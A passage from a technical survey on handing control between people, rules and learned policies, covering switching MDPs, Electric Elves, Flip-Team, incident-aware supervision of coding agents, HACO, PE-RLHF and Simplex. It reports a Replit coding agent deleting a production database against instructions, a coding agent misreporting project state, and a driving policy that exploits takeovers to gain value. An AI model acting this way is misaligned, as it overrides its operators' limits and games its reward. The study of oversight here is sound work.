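Some of this gain comes from giving the policy less to do, because the planner also handles the easy stretches during operation. With the demonstrations of all 15 users pooled, the robot with the planner succeeded at the three-piece assembly 66% of the time, while the one trained on ordinary demonstrations still never succeeded. The planner alone would probably not have finished these tasks either, because it cannot do the contact steps.

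The division of labour also avoids the problem of dissimilar teachers, because the policy trains only on the human segments and not on the planner's movements. The planner learns from about three demonstrations how a person likes to hold and position an object before starting, so it hands over in states that resemble those the policy trained on. Mandlekar and colleagues could divide the work this way because they knew beforehand which steps were difficult. The method does not help where the difficulty depends on circumstances, as with a door that is sometimes half closed. After training, no person is available to take over if the policy fails.

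## Formal models of when control should change hands

Rigter and colleagues' robot chose a controller once per attempt, and Mandlekar and colleagues fixed the handover points in advance. A car in traffic needs a selector that can switch controllers at any moment. The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process.

A Markov decision process has states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

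For switching, the state also has to include who is in charge, because a handover costs something and staying put does not. Call the human H, the hand-designed rules R and the learned policy L. In state s, supervisor j has an expected running cost C_j(s), which covers things like fuel, delay and damage, and a human cost h_j, which is high for H and low or zero for the other two. Changing from supervisor i to supervisor j adds a fee f_ij, which is zero if i and j are the same. The lowest achievable expected total cost, V, then satisfies a Bellman equation with three options:

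V(s, i) = min { f_iH + Q_H(s), f_iR + Q_R(s), f_iL + Q_L(s) }

Q_j(s) = C_j(s) + h_j + γ Σ P_j(s′ | s) V(s′, j)

Here P_j(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when j chooses the action, and the sum is over all possible next states. A computer can solve the equation by guessing V, calculating the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the new V, and repeating until the values stop changing. Because V also appears on the right-hand side, the choice of controller depends on later states. The selector may therefore call the human while the learned policy is still doing well, if the machine is heading for a state that would be hard to get out of.

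The equation treats the three supervisors as fixed, so, like Rigter's selector, it leaves out the value of teaching the policy. To include it, the state would have to describe everything the policy has learned so far, which would make the calculation far too large.

### What a switching fee does

Suppose switching between the learned policy and the rules incurs the same penalty f in either direction. If the learned policy is in charge, the selector should switch to the rules only if Q_L − Q_R is greater than f, and switch back only if Q_R − Q_L is greater than f. The current controller stays in charge within the band of width 2f between these two thresholds. The thermostat's two thresholds have the same effect, but here the switching penalty determines the width of the band.

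In an invented example, conditions alternate between two kinds. The rules incur a loss of 2 per step in both, while the learned policy incurs 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Using either alone gives an average loss of 2 per step, and always using the better one gives 1.5 before switching fees. If each spell of one condition lasts n steps, switching reduces the total loss only when the fee per switch is below n/2. The fee must therefore be below 0.5 if conditions change at every step, and with a fee of 3, switching helps only if spells last more than six steps.

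A switching penalty is a crude way to represent a handover to a person, who may need several seconds to understand the situation. The designer can represent the delay directly in the equation by adding a state in which the selector has called the person but only the rules or the learned policy can act. The rules may be the best choice during that wait even if they are rarely the best choice overall.

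### Adjustable autonomy

Research on handovers between people and software, known as adjustable autonomy, long predates current learned policies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each member had a software assistant, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered its user for presentations. Friday often lacked reliable information about where its user was or what the user wanted. It could get this information by asking the user, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

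The first version of Friday used two decision trees (branching sequences of tests) fitted to the user's earlier answers. One tree was used to choose an action and the other to decide whether to ask the user first. If the user didn't reply, Friday waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room with no news. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own.

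One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Its learned rule did not account for the annoyance to everyone else, so it treated 50 short delays as no worse than one long one.

The replacement planned a whole sequence of transfers. In the notation of Scerri and colleagues, H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the agent decide. ADH means that the agent tries first, then delays the meeting, then hands the decision to the human. The value of a sequence is the expected quality of the decision minus the cost of waiting for it, averaged over the possible reply times according to their probability. The system uses a Markov decision process to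 choose the best sequence. Scerri and colleagues, who developed the system, judged that it made sensible choices over several months and many thousands of decisions.

Delaying a meeting is a kind of fallback, with a known and modest cost.

### Learning whom to trust while acting

To solve the Bellman equation, a designer has to know how each supervisor behaves and how the machine responds. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a selector that learns both while the system runs, using a Markov decision process with two layers. The selector picks a team member in the upper layer, then that member picks an action in the lower layer and the environment moves to a new state.

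The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the probability that each member takes each action, and another for the probability of each next state. It picks a member as though the most favourable values were true. This leads it to try members it has rarely chosen, much as the allowance for uncertainty did in Rigter's selector. The ranges narrow as data accumulates.

In their main theoretical result, Balazadeh and colleagues prove that total regret, the extra cost compared with the best possible switching policy for the same team, is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. If it grew as 10√T, for example, it would be 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 10,000 after a million, so the average per step would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

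A guarantee of sublinear regret is reassuring about long-run performance but much less so about early performance, because regret can be sublinear even if every collision happens while the selector is still trying out a bad driver. The guarantee also depends on the team, since even the best switching policy can't handle ice if no team member can.

The bound improves when several teams work in similar environments, because they can share what they learn about the environment. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 3 supervisors, an algorithm that ignores the two layers has to estimate the probability of each of 1,000 next states for every state and supervisor. That is 3 million numbers per team, or 30 million for ten teams. An algorithm that uses the two layers needs 15,000 numbers per team to describe the supervisors, plus 5 million numbers about the environment that all ten teams share, for a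 total of 5.15 million. A single team would not get this saving. In simulated obstacle avoidance, Balazadeh and colleagues found that their algorithm outperformed general-purpose ones.

The method is designed for existing reinforcement learning agents, so a hand-designed controller would have to be added. That looks easy, because the controller could join as another team member, and engineers could read its actions from the code instead of estimating them. People fit less well, because the ranges are trustworthy only if a member keeps behaving as before, and a driver may behave differently by the fourth hour of a shift.

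### When the human may not take over

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) allows for the possibility that a human may not take control when a selector decides they should. In its model, Flip-Team, a human controller and a machine controller share one objective, and at every step each can stay idle or act to change who is in charge. The machine cannot take control from the human without the human's agreement.

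While the machine is in charge, it may or may not request a takeover, and the human may or may not attempt one, which gives four combinations. In the table, V_A and V_H are the expected future costs with the machine or the human in control at the next step, h is the human's cost of attempting a takeover, and a is the machine's cost of requesting one. The override propensity p is the probability that an attempted takeover succeeds when the machine has not requested it.

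| | Machine stays idle | Machine requests a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Human stays idle | V_A | V_A + a |
| Human moves to take over | p V_H + (1 − p) V_A + h | V_H + h + a |

The best joint choice is the cheapest cell. Let D = V_A − V_H, the advantage of having the human in control. An override without a request beats doing nothing if D is greater than h/p, and it beats an agreed handover if D is less than a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

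p ≥ h / (h + a)

This threshold is 0.6 with the values Banik and Hovakimyan use, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. For an attentive person with p = 0.7, an override is the best choice when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is best above that. For a distracted person with p = 0.4, an override is never best, and the machine has to ask before taking control.

In that second case, the table implies that a handover is worthwhile once D exceeds h + a, which is 0.5. The paper's theorem instead puts the boundary at a/(1 − p), or 0.33. When D is between 0.33 and 0.5, following the theorem would lead to a handover that is not worthwhile, at least by the paper's own matrix.

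Banik and Hovakimyan ran the test on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. They set p to 0.3 at first, 0.7 during the middle of the descent and 0.4 near the end.

| Who is in control | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
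| Human whenever the error exceeds 1 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's alone and 11% lower than the machine's alone. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which these figures do not support.

The simple error threshold did worse than either controller alone. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switching, but the threshold rule switched about half as often as Flip-Team. Timing seems a more likely cause. The simulation's penalty for a handover rises with the square of the error, so a rule that hands control to the human only when the error is large does so when the penalty is highest.

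The test used a formula in place of a human. Both controllers were linear-quadratic regulators, a standard hand-designed type that engineers calculate from a model of the system, and one corrected errors faster but carried a higher penalty. The test included no learned policy, and adding one would rule out the closed-form solution unless that policy were also linear. A real person also could not hand over control almost twice in three seconds, as happened in this test.

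In practice, someone also has to estimate p. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest counting how often the person overrides the machine when the machine is in charge and hasn't asked for help. But a low count can reflect either inattention or good judgement. A person who rightly leaves a reliable machine alone would score very low, and under the proposed guidelines the system might then alert them.

### Incidents that trigger further incidents

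A recent mistake can be a reason to take control even if the machine seems to be working well now. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* includes this idea in a model of a person supervising an AI agent on a long project. Its example is a recorded session of a coding agent working on a Java library. The agent tried to read a script from the wrong path, although an earlier search had found the file. Later it reported that a login step for a package manager was missing, although the source code it had inspected contained that step. The paper classes the first mistake as an action incident and the second as a state incident, meaning a false belief about the project.

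The model represents such errors with a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

rate of incidents now = baseline rate + the sum of the fading effects of all past incidents

Adding this memory improved forecasts of later errors on two archives of agent runs, one with 52 incidents across 78 sessions and the other with 270 failures across 9,017 decisions. The evidence is exploratory and doesn't establish that one error causes the next, because a hard task would also produce errors in clusters. The cause matters for supervision because checking the agent's work can break a chain of errors but can't make a hard task easier.

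The control model assumes that checking works. It has two modes: a human directs the work with AI assistance, or the AI works alone. In human mode, the controller also chooses a checking effort e between 0 and 1, which multiplies the effect of past incidents by 1 − e and leaves the baseline unchanged. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens, which is optimistic because false beliefs are often hard to spot.

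The selector is itself a learned policy, trained with PPO. It sets how urgently a switch should occur but can't order one outright. Even at the highest urgency, the average wait for a switch is about 3% of the project's length, so the paper leaves emergency stops outside the model.

The next table gives the average score over 4,096 simulated projects, after all costs. Higher is better, so −93 beats −98.

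| Method | Starting in AI mode | Starting in human mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned selector with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned selector without incident memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI mode throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human mode throughout | – | −96.0 |

With incident memory, the selector closed about 93% of the gap between permanent AI control and the approximate optimum, and 75% of the corresponding gap for permanent human control. Without it, a project that started with the human did worse than if the human had stayed in charge. That selector's state included the total number of incidents but not how recent they were, which was also relevant. The memory gave no such benefit with two other learning algorithms, and the paper's intervals account for the randomness of the simulated projects but not the randomness of training.

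The share of time the human should be in control depends heavily on how contagious errors are. At the standard setting, an unchecked incident directly triggers 0.5 others on average, given unlimited time, so a chain averages 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 incidents, including the first. At half that strength the average is 1.33, and at one and a half times it is 4. For projects that started in AI mode, the human was in control 0.9% of the time at half strength, 46.4% at the standard setting and 73.6% at the highest.

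The human's share was just as sensitive to the cost of human mode. Raising that mode's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the share from 76.0% to 13.7% in projects that started with the AI. A company that misjudged its staff costs by a quarter could therefore end up with a very different split between human and AI. Higher switching fees kept projects in the mode they started in, as expected from the band in the Bellman equation.

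The model has no hand-designed controller, only a very weak automatic safeguard in AI mode. Rules would have to be added as a third mode or as limits on the agent in both existing modes. Limits seem to suit software better. Checking that a file exists could have caught the coding agent's first error with almost no extra work, though probably not the second. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* also mentions a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Permissions are the first defence against such actions, and the paper reserves adaptive supervision for decisions that permissions don't settle.

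### The selector's own weaknesses

The selector that picks the supervisor is itself a person, a rule or a learned model, so it is likely to share the weaknesses of its kind. There is evidence for all three. A distracted person may not take over, which is why Flip-Team includes p. The error threshold in the drone test was a rule, and it did worse than no selector. Friday's second decision tree was learned, and the typical fault of learned policies is over-generalising from a few examples.

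The objection also applies to optimal selectors. A solution to the Bellman equation is a rule that a computer derives from a model, and it is only as good as the transition probabilities and costs in that model. Adding a second selector to supervise the first doesn't help, because the second has the same problem.

Choosing a supervisor can be easier than choosing an action, as the usual reply holds, but not merely because there are only three supervisors to choose from. A selector that had the full state and could predict the result of every action could pick the best action directly, and would do at least as well as any of the three. Supervisors are useful only if they have information or abilities that the selector lacks. For example, Friday couldn't determine whether its user intended to come to a meeting, but it could take into account that the user knew.

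Deciding when to hand over control is also easier when someone can detect a problem without knowing how to fix it. A passenger who has never driven can tell that a car is drifting out of its lane. A hand-written test can detect the drift too, by using a camera to check the car's distance from the lane marking, provided the drift is slow enough for the next supervisor to correct it.

A selector is also more likely to choose correctly when the supervisors' costs differ greatly. In the invented example from the first section, the cost of a novel episode is 50 with the learned policy and 21 with the rules. The selector's estimates could each be wrong by 14 and it would still prefer the rules. In a marginal episode the costs are 2 and 1.1, so wrong choices are likely, but each adds only 0.9 to the cost. A large difference doesn't help if the estimates are far too low in unfamiliar states, as a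 learned selector's may be. Such a selector might estimate the learned policy's cost in a novel episode at 0.1 and wrongly prefer it to the rules.

The reply is weakest when the selector has to predict how several similar policies would perform in a state that is new to all of them. This requires predicting each policy's action and its consequences, which is about as hard as choosing the action. The reply is strongest when one option is tolerable in almost every state. The selector can then use that option whenever the choice is uncertain, and only has to identify the states in which the learned policy is known to do well.

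Electric Elves eventually combined a computed selector with rules written by users. The selector made the everyday choices, but Scerri and colleagues found that users sometimes wanted to be sure of being asked. They let users write constraints that forbade or required particular actions by Friday, overriding the selector. With a constraint, a user could stop Friday from cancelling another meeting with the director, but only after anticipating the problem or experiencing it once.

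## Training a driving policy with human takeovers and a traffic model

Unlike the finished controllers that a selector switches between, a policy in training keeps changing. Its supervisors have to keep the machine safe and supply examples for the policy to learn from. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, used a person and a hand-designed traffic model for both tasks when training a policy to drive a simulated car. They call the method physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback (PE-RLHF). The "physics" consists of formulas for following other cars and changing lanes. The method combines the older ideas of training a policy alongside an existing controller and training one under a person who can take over the driving.

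### Learning alongside a controller

The robot arm that Rosenstein and Barto trained under a hand-made controller had to balance two sources of instruction, the controller's example and its own experience. Learners of this type keep an estimate V(s) of the reward to expect from each state. After every step they compute the surprise

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

which is positive if things went better than expected. In two earlier designs, δ multiplied the learner's imitation of its supervisor as well as its own trial and error. Early in training V is usually poor, so a good example could produce a negative δ and push the learner away from it. When δ was close to zero, the learner ignored its supervisor. Rosenstein and Barto took δ out of the imitation term, so that the arm copied the controller whatever the value estimate happened to be. PE-RLHF gives the value estimate much more power, because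 that estimate determines whose example the policy learns from.

The same is true of RL-AR, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024). Like the robot arm, it carries out a weighted average of two actions, with weight w(s) on the safe controller's action and the rest on the learner's. The safe action comes from model predictive control, a hand-designed method that plans several steps ahead using an approximate model of the system and written safety limits, carries out the first step, and plans again. The weight starts close to 1 in every state, and a neural network then moves it towards the blend with the highest estimated value.

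Tian and colleagues say RL-AR relies more on the safe controller in poorly explored states. Rosenstein and Barto's selector measured exploration directly by counting visits, but RL-AR has no such count. Exploration affects its weight indirectly, because frequently visited states supply most of the training data and so influence the weight most. But a neural network generalises, so training on familiar states can also lower the safe controller's weight in unfamiliar ones, and nothing in the training objective prevents this.

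The simulated tests covered four tasks: two versions of blood-glucose control, a chemical reactor, and a pole balanced on a cart. RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any task, over five runs each. The same learner without the safe controller failed in 19 to 99 of its first 100 episodes on average, depending on the task. After training, RL-AR scored higher than the safe controller on every task and roughly matched or beat the learner alone.

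The protection is limited by the accuracy of the safe controller's model. Tian and colleagues made a simulated patient less and less like the one in the model. Failures, all caused by the safe controller, appeared once two parameters had both fallen to three eighths or less of their assumed values.

They also give a limit on how far the blend's expected return can differ from the safe controller's, which shrinks to zero as w(s) approaches 1. The formula uses only the weight in the starting state. That can't be sufficient, because the weight could be 1 in that state and 0 in the next, where the learner would be driving. The guarantee makes sense only if the weight stays high along the whole route.

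### Learning from takeovers

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used a person at a steering wheel instead of a controller. Their method, HACO, trains a policy in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates unlimited roads and places traffic, cones and warning triangles on them. The policy drives while the person watches. When danger is approaching, the person presses a paddle beside the wheel to take over and drives the car out of it.

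HACO needs no reward during training, which avoids the difficult task of writing a formula for good driving. When the person takes over, training raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the action the policy proposed. These estimates propagate to earlier states, discounted by γ, so states that lead to approved driving also gain value.

It also creates a loophole. Takeovers bring high-value human actions, so a policy trained on value alone can score well by provoking them. To prevent this, HACO applies a penalty at the first step of every takeover:

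c = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the policy's action and the person's, where each action is a vector of steering and throttle. The penalty is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Without this penalty, the trained car drove straight at the edge of the road and never reached its destination.

The penalty is graded because people react late. By the time someone has taken the wheel, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty would punish the correction. When Li and colleagues tried a flat penalty of 1, the trained car did not move from its starting point. However, the graded penalty depends on the angle between the policy's action and the person's, not on the size of either action. A policy that brakes gently where the person brakes hard therefore incurs no penalty, and it can learn to brake harder only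 from the value estimate.

Training HACO took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The trained car then reached its destination in 83% of test episodes on roads it had not seen. The best learner without human help did so in 82%, but it needed a million training steps and had about 2,768 safety violations along the way, compared with 30 for HACO. The two were about equally safe in testing, so human supervision made training much shorter and safer but did not noticeably improve the finished driver.

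The person's habits also affected the result. People tend to slow a car down to rescue it, and the trained policy drove slowly and often gave way at intersections. In another test, the person intervened less often but for longer each time, and the success rate fell to 40%. Li and colleagues ran this test only once, with one person, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### One step of PE-RLHF

PE-RLHF keeps most of HACO and adds a check on the person. A training step goes as follows.

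1. The policy receives the car's own state, the route and 240 distance measurements, and proposes a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting.
2. The person lets the proposal through or takes over. If there is no takeover, the car carries out the policy's action, and the traffic model plays no part.
3. After a takeover, the traffic model computes an action of its own.
4. A selector estimates the value of both actions. The car carries out the person's action if its estimated value is higher by at least 0.5, and otherwise carries out the traffic model's.
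5. The policy learns from the chosen action in the same way as in HACO, including the penalty for having provoked a takeover.

The traffic model has two parts, both widely used in traffic research. The intelligent driver model (IDM) sets the acceleration:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

In these formulas, v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car in front and s* the desired gap. Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing, a is the maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking. Huang and colleagues chose a cautious standstill distance s₀ of 10 metres and a time gap T of 1.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second behind a car of equal speed, the desired gap is therefore 25 metres. If v₀ is 20 metres per second and a is 2 metres per second squared, the car accelerates at about 1.4 metres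 per second squared when the actual gap is 50 metres and brakes at about 1.25 when it is 20 metres.

The other part, MOBIL, handles lane changes. It takes the acceleration the car would gain by changing lanes and adds one tenth of the combined gain or loss for the drivers behind it in the old and new lanes. The car changes lanes if the total is above 0.2. For example, if the car would gain 0.5 and the drivers behind it would lose a combined 1, the total is 0.4, so the car changes lanes.

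These rules mainly deal with other moving vehicles, and they often leave the car stuck behind a row of cones or a broken-down lorry. A person can easily drive around these obstacles but may get tired or distracted. Huang and colleagues use a roadblock to show how the person and the rules are meant to share control. The person takes over and swerves left, and the selector accepts this. The person then keeps drifting towards the edge of the road until the traffic model's action has the higher estimated value, and the selector switches to it.

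The selector averages the estimates of several neural networks. These are trained beforehand on data from a warm-up period in which a person drives continuously, by default for 10,000 steps. Their training target includes a reward, so PE-RLHF still requires one to be defined for the selector, even though the policy doesn't need one.

### What the intervention rate controls

During training, the car's behaviour is a mixture of the policy's driving and the takeovers. After training, the policy drives alone and may reach states that it rarely met while someone was correcting it. Huang and colleagues give a bound on this difference. Let d_mix and d_L be the shares of time that the mixture and the learned policy spend in each state. Then

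‖d_mix − d_L‖₁ ≤ β × γ/(1 − γ) × D

where D is the average disagreement between the person's and the policy's choices of action, and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of this disagreement that falls in takeover states. They call β the weighted intervention rate. A similar bound covers the difference in expected return, with β D multiplied by the largest possible reward and by 1/(1 − γ)². The formulas refer to the person's actions, but the same argument works with whichever action the selector picks.

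The bound is too loose to give a useful numerical limit. Both distances range from 0, for identical behaviour, to 2. The experiments use a γ of 0.99, so γ/(1 − γ) is 99. If takeovers fill 26% of the steps and the disagreement in them averages only 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.26 × 0.1 × 99, or about 2.6. The left-hand side can't exceed 2, so the bound holds even if the two patterns of driving have nothing in common.

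The bound's direction is still informative. The less the policy depends on takeovers, the better its training record represents how it will drive alone, which is another reason to penalise takeovers. But a second bound in the paper is a reason to allow more of them, because the mixture's return stays close to the person's only when β is near 1. A high takeover rate early in training and a low one later would be a sensible compromise, provided the rate falls because the policy has improved and not because the person has stopped paying attention, as could happen with Flip-Team's override count. When Huang and colleagues had the person take over less often, the success rate dropped from 85% to 58%.

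### The promised floor

The central claim for PE-RLHF is that its policy does at least as well as the traffic model even when the person drives badly. The supporting theorem concerns the hybrid policy, which chooses between the person's action and the traffic model's at every step:

J_hybrid = max(J_human, J_traffic) ≥ J_traffic

J is the expected return. The equals sign understates the return of a perfect selector, which beats both the person and the traffic model if each is better on a different half of a road. The floor requires only the inequality, which holds when the values are exact.

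The theorem does not account for errors in the networks' value estimates. Suppose each estimate can be wrong by up to e. The selector prefers the person only if the estimated advantage is at least 0.5, so the true advantage is at least 0.5 − 2e, and the margin guarantees the floor if e is no more than 0.25. In the simulator's ordinary reward, one point corresponds to about one metre of progress. If the selector trains on that reward, its estimates for the rest of the journey must be accurate to within about 25 centimetres for the guarantee to hold. With errors of 1 point, each step could lose 1.5 points relative to the traffic model, and the discounted total could reach 1.5/(1 − 0.99) = 150 in the worst case. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, but the floor is no longer guaranteed.

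That calculation is also generous. The networks estimate the return if a competent driver drives from the next step on, but the calculation assumes that the traffic model does. The networks may therefore give a high value to an overtaking manoeuvre that a fresh driver would finish safely, even when the person at the wheel is too tired to finish it. This makes the selector most misleading with the kind of driver it is supposed to guard against.

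The traffic model also cannot help when a person fails to take over, because the policy is then in charge and the selector never compares its action with the traffic model's. Huang and colleagues name fatigue and distraction as reasons for adding the traffic model, but the most obvious risk with a distracted person is that they notice the danger late or not at all. PE-RLHF guards against the narrower problem of bad steering during a takeover. Checking the policy's own action against a safe controller at every step would cover late and missed takeovers, and overriding a policy in this way is common in deployed systems.

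Even a perfect guarantee of minimum return would not guarantee safety, because the reward is based on progress, speed and arrival, while collisions count separately. In the experiments, one ordinary learner had a higher return than the traffic model (277 against 206) but more than four times its collision cost. The theorem also covers only the hybrid policy, not the learned policy that eventually drives alone, which may imitate the hybrid's choices imperfectly.

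### Results in simulation

Huang and colleagues also used MetaDrive, with 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. The safety cost is one point for each time step the car spends in collision. They compared experienced supervisors, who had at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator, with novices, who had less than one. The table shows total safety cost during training, then success and safety cost per episode in the tests.

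| Method | Training steps | Safety cost in training | Test success | Safety cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving | – | – | 100% | 0.03 |
| Traffic model alone | – | – | 31% | 0.49 |
| Learner alone (SAC) | 1,000,000 | 1,130 | 65% | 0.52 |
| HACO, experienced | 30,000 | 37 | 82% | 1.45 |
| HACO, novice | 30,000 | 166 | 75% | 1.88 |
| PE-RLHF, experienced | 30,000 | 17 | 85% | 0.47 |
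| PE-RLHF, novice | 30,000 | 35 | 83% | 0.77 |

All of these figures come from the developers of PE-RLHF, and the rows for HACO and PE-RLHF are averages over three runs.

The comparison between HACO and PE-RLHF is the best evidence for adding the rules. When a novice supervised, the traffic model reduced the safety cost of training by 79%. A novice with the traffic model trained the car about as safely as an experienced person without it. The success rate changed less, by eight percentage points for novices and three for experienced supervisors. Results varied widely between runs, but safety improved for both groups, during training and in the tests.

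The evidence for the floor is weaker. The policy's safety cost is practically the same as the traffic model's with an experienced supervisor (0.47 against 0.49), but clearly higher with a novice (0.77). This comparison is a little unfair to the policy, which covered about 176 metres per episode, while the traffic model often got stuck and covered only 109. Per kilometre, the safety cost is about 4.5 for the traffic model, 4.4 for the novice-trained policy and 2.7 for the policy with the experienced supervisor, so the floor roughly holds on that measure. However, the policies' figures are averages of the maximum values at the last checkpoint, while the traffic model's are plain averages, so differences this small are weak evidence.

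The combination produced a driver much more capable than the rules and much cheaper to run than a person, but none of the trained policies drove nearly as safely as the person.

Huang and colleagues report that PE-RLHF needs 74% less training data than traditional reinforcement learning and cuts training time from over 30 hours to 1. The *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* project page repeats both figures. However, going from a million steps to 30,000 is a 97% reduction. The 74% figure matches the share of PE-RLHF's steps in which no person supplied the action, which is not a measure of data saved. People supplied the action in 7,860 of the 30,000 steps, or 26%.

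PE-RLHF took less time to train than the ordinary learner because it needed fewer steps. Their speeds were similar, at about 30,000 and 26,000 steps an hour. The traffic model contributed little to the time saved, since HACO also took about an hour. PE-RLHF's hour requires a person's full attention, whereas the ordinary learner's 38 hours of computing can run unattended. The 7,860 human steps also can't include a warm-up of 10,000 steps with a person driving throughout. Adding it would bring the human share to about 45% of 40,000 steps and the training time to roughly an hour and 20 minutes.

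The baseline may also be weak. The same kind of learner, trained for the same number of steps in the same simulator, succeeded 82% of the time in Li and colleagues' experiments but 65% in Huang and colleagues', which used a sparser reward that is harder to learn from. Compared with the stronger result, PE-RLHF's success rate is only three percentage points higher, though it is still far safer during training.

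### What the selector did with novices

The selector used an experienced supervisor's action in about 60% to 70% of takeovers throughout training. For novices, the share started at a similar level but fell almost to zero after about 25,000 steps. Huang and colleagues think the novices' driving got worse, possibly from fatigue. Alternatively, the policy may have been able to handle easy situations by then, so takeovers happened only in hard ones, where novices drove badly or the networks' estimates were least reliable.

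In either case, the novices determined only when to take control from the policy, and the traffic model determined what the car did next. This may be a good use of inexperienced people, but it works badly where the traffic model is weak. A novice who takes over to steer around a row of cones would hand the car to rules that tend to stop behind the cones. A real driver might also be alarmed to turn the wheel and have the car do something else.

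Removing parts of the method shows how much it relies on the selector. With one value network instead of several, the safety cost in tests rose from 0.47 to 0.89, although success fell only to 80%. Without the penalty on takeovers, success fell to 32%. The safety cost was 0.74 with only the lane-change rules and 0.98 with only the car-following rules, so both parts of the traffic model seem to contribute. Huang and colleagues ran these variations only once because human time was limited.

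PE-RLHF chooses one teacher's action at a time, so it avoids blending a swerve with a stop. The policy still trains on both teachers' styles, so it could have the problem with dissimilar teachers that Rigter and colleagues suspected in their navigation task. The trained cars learned to overtake, a skill the rules lacked. They overtook 16 vehicles in the tests with an experienced supervisor and about 12 with a novice, while the traffic model overtook none.

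Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards real vehicles and less human effort. H-DSAC uses human-guided training on a real vehicle, where a late takeover has physical consequences. In UniIntervene++, a learned agent makes most of the interventions, with a human as backup. This could remove much of the human effort, but the intervening agent, like any learned selector, may fail in the same unfamiliar states as the policy it corrects. The human then makes fewer takeovers but has to recognise when both have failed.

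## A simple verified controller behind a stronger learned one

PE-RLHF brought in its traffic model only after a human takeover, then used learned value estimates to choose between the human's action and the model's. The Simplex architecture checks the stronger controller at every step, using a test that doesn't depend on anything learned. Normally, a complex controller that nobody has been able to verify runs the machine. Engineers have proved that a simple backup controller keeps the machine safe, given their model of the system. A switch gives control to the backup before the machine can leave the recoverable region.

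### An answer to risky software upgrades

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex in the early 1990s so that factories and armed forces could change their control software without shutting anything down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve the product. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the code had stopped production and the technician who wrote the code had left.

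The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This doesn't help against a bug that all the copies share, and it makes upgrades difficult. A new version has no effect until it runs on a majority of the computers, and if it is faulty, it then brings the system down. Sha and colleagues instead allowed controllers with different outputs, as long as each met the same safety requirements. One of their everyday examples is an aeroplane's oxygen mask, which works differently from a pressurised cabin but also keeps passengers alive.

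Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a computer keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later paper by Sha, explains the principle with a sorting example. Bubble sort is slow, but simple enough to prove correct. Suppose a much faster program exists that nobody can verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

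A simple program can check the output of a complex sorting program because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. Checking a steering command is harder, since there may be no way to tell which command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. It allows any command that passes, even a poor one.

The test checks only the resulting state, so the complex controller can be of any kind. In one of Sha's examples, it is a hospital patient with a button that releases morphine. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Crenshaw's (2008) thesis, completed under Sha, generalises Simplex to a way of combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

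Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. The 777 shows that the pattern is practical, but neither of its controllers is a learned policy.

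### When the switch has to act

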